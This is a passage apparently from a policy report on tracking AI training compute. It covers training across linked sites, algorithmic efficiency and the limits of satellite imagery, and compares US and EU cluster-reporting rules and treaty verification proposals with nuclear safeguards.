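A site's power sets an upper limit on the training that can happen there, but a developer's largest run can exceed that limit because the developer can train one model across several linked sites.

In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes the connected sites as "a network of sites supporting that one job." This explains the network's purpose but does not show that Microsoft has trained a particular model across both sites.

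Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among data center buildings near each other. Nvidia tested a similar method by training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the model. After every batch of training data, the sites exchange parameter updates, much as the chips in one cluster do. This is practical if the exchange takes much less time than processing the batch.

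Epoch AI tests this with a deliberately extreme example, a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, with 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable between them. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites process each batch in about 4.8 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, the update is 1.15 petabits (10^15 bits), so the exchange takes:

1.15 petabits / 6 petabits a second = 0.19 seconds for the data

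4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 0.02 seconds for the signal to travel

The total is about 0.22 seconds, or less than 5% of the processing time. Even if the chips were idle during the exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five extra days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

Such a run would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4. None of the 23 sites would have more than about 800 MW. An analyst who measured the largest one perfectly and assumed the run took place there would put the limit at 4 × 10^27 FLOP, less than a tenth of the true figure.

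Nobody has built this network, and each of its links would carry 30 times as much data as a large transatlantic cable. But a single site can already have far less compute than its user has in total. At the end of 2025, two buildings were running at Stargate Abilene, with 50,000 chips each. Together they had about 253,000 H100e, while OpenAI had about 1.74 million in total by Epoch AI's estimate. In 90 days at 30% utilization, the Abilene chips could do 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and all of OpenAI's chips could do 8.0 × 10^27. The limit on a single training run was somewhere between these two numbers, depending on which sites had fast enough connections and how many chips OpenAI could spare from serving users.

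Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single large campuses when they can get enough power, because each link between sites complicates the engineering and can fail. xAI's reported delays in connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers support this. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation are easier to spread across sites, because each site can generate answers without constantly exchanging updates with the others. As developers do more of this work, the capacity of a single site will limit them less.

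Outsiders can learn only a little from cables. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second is far too slow for a large model, so a new high-capacity line between two campuses hints that the owner wants to use them together. Long new routes also need permits. But a company may be able to use existing cables, and a cable's permit doesn't show what data will pass through it.

Splitting a training run also makes it easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. A group of 5,000 H100s needs only about 7 MW, which is below the size that satellite images reliably reveal. If the connections between them were good enough, 20 such groups could do 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilization, close to the estimated training compute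 of Grok 4.

### Why training compute says less about capability

Even a correct figure for training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Developers keep finding better training methods, model designs and data, so they need less compute to reach a given level of capability. This improvement is called algorithmic efficiency. If it reduces the compute needed by a factor of g each year, then a capability that takes C today will take this much after t years:

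compute needed = C / g^t

A law or treaty might set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute seem risky today. With GB200-generation chips at 30% utilization, a 90-day run of that size needs about 18 MW of IT power. The table shows what training a model of the same capability would require if only the algorithms improved. The yearly gains are examples, not estimates.

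| Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | IT power for a 90-day run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.5 MW |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 MW |
| 10 times | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.2 MW |

With any of these gains, within two years a run that once needed a recognizable data center would fit in a building that looks like an ordinary business from above. Better chips would further reduce the power the run needs. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then have to watch many more sites, and outside observation is worst at finding small ones.

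Compute still matters as algorithms become more efficient, because the firms with the most chips benefit from those gains too. If two developers have similar algorithms, the one with ten times the compute can probably still train the stronger model. Compute is therefore a better guide to which developer is currently ahead than to whether a model has reached a fixed level of capability. It is a less useful guide if one developer has secretly found a much better method, since observing its data centers would not reveal it.

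Developers can also improve a model's results after pretraining. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that progress increasingly comes from using more computing power to run models, either to let them work longer on each user's request or to produce better answers that models are then trained on. In the first case, the same trained model becomes more capable with more computing power, so its training compute understates what it can do.

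This shift may make a firm's total capacity somewhat more informative than any estimate of its largest run, because the same chips determine how much inference it can run. Outside methods are also better at estimating total capacity than the largest run. But an outsider couldn't tell whether the firm was using that capacity to answer millions of simple questions or to let a few models work on hard problems for days.

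### Heim and Pilz's doubts about satellite images

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Heim and Pilz doubted in 2024 that satellite images reveal much about a site's chips or show its power consumption.

The Federation replies that images still let outsiders check visible equipment and construction progress independently of the owner, and that they support broad estimates of capacity. It concedes that images don't show processors or other indoor hardware, and that the results approximate a site's capacity rather than measure the energy it uses. It also doubts that analysts can reliably find large data centers from images alone if they don't already know where to look.

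The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Heim and Pilz asked how well images can track computing power, while the Federation mostly defends using them to track buildings. Later evidence favors the Federation on power capacity, since Epoch AI thinks most of its own estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4. But Heim and Pilz are right about power consumption, because even a thermal image can't show how heavily a site is being used. They are also right that chip counts need other evidence, as the count at Horinger did.

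The Federation recommends satellite images as one way to verify future international agreements on AI, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has a team that analyzes images for nuclear safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Heim co-wrote, gives satellite images a smaller role, as a less robust supplement to six main methods.

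### What needs access to the site

Baker and colleagues ask how countries could check each other's compliance with rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. They divide the problem into four tasks. They don't rate how well outside observation does each one, but its record so far suggests the following.

| Task | What outside observation can add |
|---|---|
| Confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed | Almost nothing |
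| Confirm test results and other properties of declared models, data and code | Nothing |
| Account for all the work done at known data centers | An upper limit on the total |
| Rule out hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips | Good evidence about large sites, little about small ones |

Three of Baker and colleagues' six methods use equipment inside the data center: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and intelligence gathering. Intelligence gathering may not need the other country's consent, but Baker and colleagues consider its effectiveness unclear.

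Power readings are much more useful when inspectors also have a list of declared work. Inspectors can repeat part of a declared job on computers they trust, see how much computing and power it should take, and compare the total for all declared jobs with the meter readings. They then only have to find out whether any computing is missing from the list, and no longer need to recognize training from how power use changes over time.

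Scher and Thiergart describe the same idea in terms of chip-hours. A data center keeps a register of what its chips do, and inspectors verify enough of it to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and the limit is 10^26 FLOP. At 30% utilization the site could do 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so inspectors would have to account for about 78% of the chip-hours. If a cheating operator could reach 40% utilization, inspectors would have to account for 84%. An outsider who knows only the site's power cannot account for any of the chip-hours.

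Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify the work from power readings alone if a government were trying to deceive the inspectors. It could be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then compare the readings with correctly labeled examples. Another proposal avoids classification by limiting how fast groups of, say, 128 chips can send data to each other. Training updates contain far more data than the text a model writes. If such a group wrote 100,000 words or word fragments a second at 4 bytes each, it would send out 0.4 megabytes a second. To exchange a 16-bit update for a model with a trillion parameters every five seconds, it would need to send 400 gigabytes a second, a million times as much. Inspectors would still have to visit the site to make sure nobody had removed the limit.

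Scher and Thiergart prefer to locate computing power by tracking chips rather than by searching for secret data centers. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips at the factory or in declared data centers and then use cameras to check that they stay there.

Researchers disagree about how soon these methods could work. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs and interviews could start with little preparation, but that operators could probably evade the technical methods until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes furthest, proposing that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages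 and work logs. The inspectors would learn most of what outside observation can't show, but each government would have to let a rival see some of its most valuable secrets. The technical methods take longer to develop mainly because they are designed to avoid exposing those secrets.

A milder form of inside access has already begun. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the independent organizations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they give less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

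Assessors with access to training records could probably have confirmed the August pause quickly if OpenAI had asked them to. Their first assignments cover the models' behavior and the company's safeguards, but not accounting for its chips. They also depend on OpenAI for part of what they can publish. Apollo's team of six may report something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

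## Laws that make firms report large computing clusters

OpenAI's outside assessors see what the company has agreed to show them. A law could instead require every owner of a large cluster to report it, including owners with no supplier that others could ask about the cluster. The United States nearly had such a rule in 2024.

### The American precedent

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies, individuals and other organizations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The requirement applied to whoever had the cluster, so it covered clusters in self-built data centers as well as those owned by cloud companies.

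Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, a cluster had to be reported if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections of over 100 gigabits a second and could theoretically do 10^20 operations a second for AI training. Developers also had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The two thresholds are fairly consistent, because a cluster of 10^20 operations a second running at 30% utilization would do 10^26 operations in about 39 days.

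The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. Its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024, would have replaced this one-time survey with a regular reporting requirement.

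A company would have had to email BIS in any quarter when it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, was acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. After filing, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this each quarter until it had done so for seven quarters in a row. The rule covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

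The proposed rule had little detail on clusters. It listed four topics that BIS's questions had to address, all of them about models, such as how a company protects its training runs and what its safety tests found. BIS could also ask about other topics, and would have had to do so to get the cluster locations and computing power that the order required.

The public would not have seen the answers, because the Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense.

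The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, uses a November 2024 copy in which the rule was still a proposal. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. But the power to demand the reports came from the Defense Production Act, so a later president could require them again as long as Congress keeps that power in force.

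### The threshold in megawatts

A cluster needs about 50,500 H100s, drawing about 73 MW of IT power, to reach 10^20 operations a second at peak 8-bit speed. With GB200-generation chips, 20,000 chips and about 42 MW are enough. In 16-bit arithmetic, the chip counts and power double.

| Needed for 10^20 operations a second | H100 | GB200 generation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 8-bit | 50,500 | 20,000 |
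| IT power, 8-bit | 73 MW | 42 MW |
| Chips, 16-bit | 101,000 | 40,000 |
| IT power, 16-bit | 147 MW | 84 MW |

Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order did not specify the number format. The order didn't mention sparsity either, and counting the H100's advertised speed with sparsity would have lowered the 8-bit threshold to about 37 MW. The owner of a 100 MW site full of H100s could therefore have counted in 16-bit and argued that the site was below the threshold, while the government could have argued that it was well above.

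Commerce's proposed rule partly settled this by excluding sparsity and counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it named no number format. A cluster's "theoretical maximum" for AI training most naturally means its speed in the fastest format that developers can train in, which was 8-bit for the H100. GB200-generation chips can also do 4-bit arithmetic, at twice their 8-bit speed. If 4-bit training becomes normal, the same wording would cover a site with 10,000 of these chips and only 21 MW of IT power.

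A fixed threshold in operations a second therefore covers smaller sites as chips improve. This may be reasonable, since a cluster at the threshold can do the same amount of training in a month whatever its physical size. But more owners would have to report, including some whose clusters are tiny compared with those of the leading developers. BIS planned to update the threshold, which could have limited the number of companies reporting. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing thresholds to decide who must report.

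A threshold in megawatts exempts more computing power as chips become more efficient. If the law exempts sites below 50 MW of IT power, an owner can run about 34,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) unreported with H100s, and about 60,000 with GB200-generation chips.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Neither American nor EU law now seems to have a direct replacement for the order's requirement to report computing clusters. Firms have to report on buildings under energy laws and on models under AI laws.

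| Law or survey | Status in early December 2026 | Who reports | What they report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | In force | Data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power | Location, owner, IT power, energy and water use | Mostly totals |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of general-purpose models | Training compute and safety measures | A summary of the training data |
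| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Safety plans and serious incidents | The safety plans |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Safety plans and serious incidents | The safety plans |
| US data center survey (Form EIA-872) | Proposed | Data centers with at least 1 MW of IT capacity | Energy use and related features of the site | Totals |
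| US utility survey (Form 861) | Congress has passed a change | Utilities | Electricity sold to data centers | Probably each utility's total |

The European energy rules come closest to covering clusters. Their threshold is 500 kW, enough to power only about 340 H100s, so they cover sites far too small to recognize in satellite images. Operators must report every year to an EU database, which publishes totals rather than data on individual sites. They must also publish some of the information themselves, but can withhold business secrets. Operators don't have to report how many AI accelerators a site has or which developer uses them.

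The EU AI Act covers training compute, the quantity that outsiders are worst at estimating. A developer must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and must keep a record of the model's training compute that the Commission's AI Office can ask to see. The regulator can therefore learn how much computing went into a model without knowing where the developer did it. Because these duties apply only to models, a company could build a cluster ten times the size of the American threshold and not have to report anything to the AI Office until it used the cluster to train a model.

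California's law is also about models. The largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of how they have assessed the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, a use that observers can't see. The law doesn't require them to list the data centers where those models run.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has proposed, but not yet adopted, an energy survey of data centers. In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot studies covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area. In April, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the agency said it planned to develop a mandatory survey. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the formal notice appeared on November 27 and that comments are open until January 26, 2027. EIA expects 1,400 data centers to respond once a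 year, starting in 2027.

The notice doesn't list the questions or state that answering is mandatory. The pilots asked about servers, energy and cooling, so the national survey could collect some information about the computers. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would count as one facility, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). That definition suits self-built AI sites, where a single building may be only an eighth of the site.

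EIA would collect the answers under a law that restricts them to statistical use, so it couldn't publish one company's figures or give them to an AI regulator.

Utilities may soon have to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately from their other sales. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, attributes this requirement to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), an energy permitting bill that Congress sent to Trump in early December. He was expected to sign it, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). Utilities would report the sales on EIA's existing Form 861, according to 商傳媒. EIA already publishes the form's sales figures for each utility, so the new figure might reveal how much electricity a small utility's only big data center buys, unless EIA withholds it. Electricity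 that a site generates itself is not a sale and would probably not appear.

FERC has approved a registry to which utilities in the PJM grid region will have to report every customer of 50 MW or more, according to 商傳媒. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* describes it as a record of each site's location, its load in megawatts and whether it brings its own power supply. PJM will share this information with state governments, which need to know whose power to cut first in a shortage. The registry would give a regulator a good starting list of large sites, though it includes factories and has no information about chips.

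### Proposals to ask for more

H.R. 9183, a bill before Congress, would require AI data centers above 50 MW to report their environmental impact to the EPA every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The EPA would post each site's report online, except for confidential business information. It could fine an operator whose report was more than six months late, but the bill doesn't set the amount. A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary.

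The bill covers sites used for AI training, inference or deployment, so an owner would at least confirm that a building is used for AI. The exception for business information could easily cover everything else, because an owner might treat even its exact electricity use as confidential.

ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) recommends that Congress direct EIA to collect standardized, mandatory reports that break down each facility's electricity use. It argues that without these reports, grid operators have to plan for the worst case, which is expensive. It also notes that researchers' estimates of the energy used by one chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

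Treaty proposals go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility.

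Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and need only 23 kW of IT power. At 30% utilization, they take about 12 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where a training run needs approval, and more than three years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where runs are banned. The cluster limit makes sense given these training limits, because a smaller cluster could complete a run that needs approval but would take so long to reach the banned level that inspectors would have time to find it.

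Koopmanschap and Barten compared this draft with seven other proposals and found that only four of the eight set any threshold. Two of the other seven also set thresholds for a cluster's speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a license for clusters that reach 10^17 operations a second, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require one at 10^18. The table converts these thresholds to numbers of H100s, based on the chip's 8-bit speed.

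| Source | Reporting, licensing or monitoring starts at | H100s | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100e | 16 | 23 kW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 operations a second | 51 | 73 kW |
| Aguirre | 10^18 operations a second | 505 | 0.7 MW |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations a second | 50,500 | 73 MW |

Satellite images become unreliable for finding data centers below about 10 MW. An analyst could have used them to find most of the sites the American order covered, but couldn't rely on them to find clusters near the lower limits of any of the treaty proposals. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate existing chips by combining mandatory reports with sales records, intelligence, power data, inspections and whistleblowers. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

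### What a report adds, and what it costs

A regulator would learn the number and type of chips at a site from an honest report. Outsiders can estimate the site's computing capacity only to within a factor of about 1.55, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). For custom chips such as Google's TPUs, the report might be the only good source.

Reporting clusters alone would reveal little about training. Knowing a site's chips exactly would reduce the uncertainty in an outsider's estimate of a training run's compute only from a factor of 3.0 to about 2.7, because most of the error comes from how the owner uses the chips. It therefore mattered that the proposed American rule required companies to report both their clusters and their training runs above 10^26 operations. The cluster reports would have shown what a company could do, and the training reports would have shown some of what it was doing.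 Neither would have covered the use of a cluster only for inference or for many smaller experiments. To cover those uses, a law would also have to ask for each cluster's main users and roughly how its time is divided.

The burden on the largest firms would be small. BIS estimated that reporting would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. At the $94.94 an hour that EIA uses for its survey, that is about $475,000, while a single 50 MW site costs around $1.5 billion. EIA's survey would take each data center less than nine hours. Burden is a much stronger objection to a threshold of 16 H100s, which would cover university laboratories and small companies that have no compliance staff.

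Companies also worry that a rival could learn a lot from a list of their chips. The government can keep the reports confidential, as BIS would have done, but then the public has to trust it to read them properly. Letting companies choose whether to publish doesn't solve this. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, sent data centers a survey of more than 250 questions, and 95% of the projects responded. When it asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, only six were open to it, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

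ERCOT thought the reluctance was partly about exact locations, and offered to publish the county instead of the coordinates. The security worry is reasonable, because a file combining the address, chips and power supply of every large cluster would help a saboteur or a foreign government. But hiding the address of a gigawatt campus achieves little when the campus is visible in free satellite images and its owner may have announced it. A regulator could keep the full file confidential and publish only each company's total, perhaps after a delay of some months.

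A company could also try to stay below the threshold by splitting its chips between data centers. Under the original order, it would not have had to report two data centers with 40,000 H100s each, because the definition required all the machines to be in one data center. The proposed rule dropped that requirement and counted together any machines joined by data center networking of more than 300 gigabits a second. This closed the gap but may have opened another, because a cluster with links of 200 gigabits a second met the order's definition but not the rule's.

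A better answer is to add up everything one owner has. BAAJA already does this in its protections for other electricity customers, which apply to data centers of 20 MW or more. The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains that several sites under common ownership can count together. A project built in phases counts if it can reasonably be expected to reach 20 MW eventually. A cluster law with the same wording would make splitting pointless for a company that owned the pieces openly, but it would not catch one that put them in the names of unconnected shell companies.

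The most serious objection is that a company can lie, and at a self-built site no cloud company can contradict it. The proposed American rule let BIS send back incomplete answers and ask for clarification within seven days. The Defense Production Act also allows inspections, but an agency will inspect only if it already suspects something.

### Checking declarations from outside

Outside observation is more useful for checking a firm's declaration than for replacing it. With a declaration, an analyst only has to check whether the site looks as it should if the declaration is true, instead of estimating every quantity from scratch.

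Suppose a company declares 19,000 GB200-generation chips at a site, just below the threshold of 10^20. The chips would need about 40 MW of IT power. If a satellite image shows cooling equipment for 100 MW, the usual range of error is 71 to 140 MW, well above what the declared chips would need. The company may have an innocent explanation, such as having installed cooling for chips that haven't arrived. A thermal drone could show whether most of the cooling units are warm. The image also gives the regulator a reason to ask for the utility's meter readings, which would largely settle the matter.

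A company could understate its chips by a smaller amount without being caught. If it declared only about 71% of them, its report would still be within the normal error of the cooling estimate. At a site the size of Colossus 2, this would hide about 317,000 H100e, more than six times the American threshold. A company could also report its electrical power correctly but misstate which chips it uses. Declaring GB200-generation chips as H100s would understate its computing power by 43%. No image would reveal this, but Nvidia's sales records could, which is a good reason to make chip sellers report as well.

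Permits and utility records help most with dates and ownership. An air permit in the name of an unfamiliar subsidiary can show that a company left a site off the list of sites it reported. EIA could also compare the two federal electricity surveys, but only for statistical purposes. Data centers would report how much electricity they used and utilities how much they sold, so a large difference in one state would suggest either missing reports or a lot of private generation.

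Nuclear safeguards have worked in a similar way for decades. Countries declare their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the declarations. The agency also uses satellite images to look for anything undeclared. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme for AI chips would also start with declarations, which would cover most existing chips when a country joined. Governments would then search for the rest.

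Outside observation can help show that a site needs explaining, as satellite images did for the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. An Iranian opposition group revealed the site in August 2002, and independent analysts published images of it in December. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in February 2003 and found out what it was.

Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the plant, because its agreement required it to submit the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Firms could make the same argument under a law on clusters. The proposed American rule would have required them to report plans six months ahead, but it was unclear whether "developing" a cluster begins with clearing the land or with installing the chips. If it begins with the chips, satellites could show a campus more than a year before its owner had to report it. If owners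 had to report from the start of construction, analysts could compare the declaration with the site at every stage.

The comparison with nuclear safeguards is limited because chips keep no physical trace of the models they have trained. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can wipe a surface with a cloth and find particles of enriched uranium years after the work that produced them. If a company falsely declares a training run as inference, inspectors have to catch it during the run or find it in records the company was required to keep.
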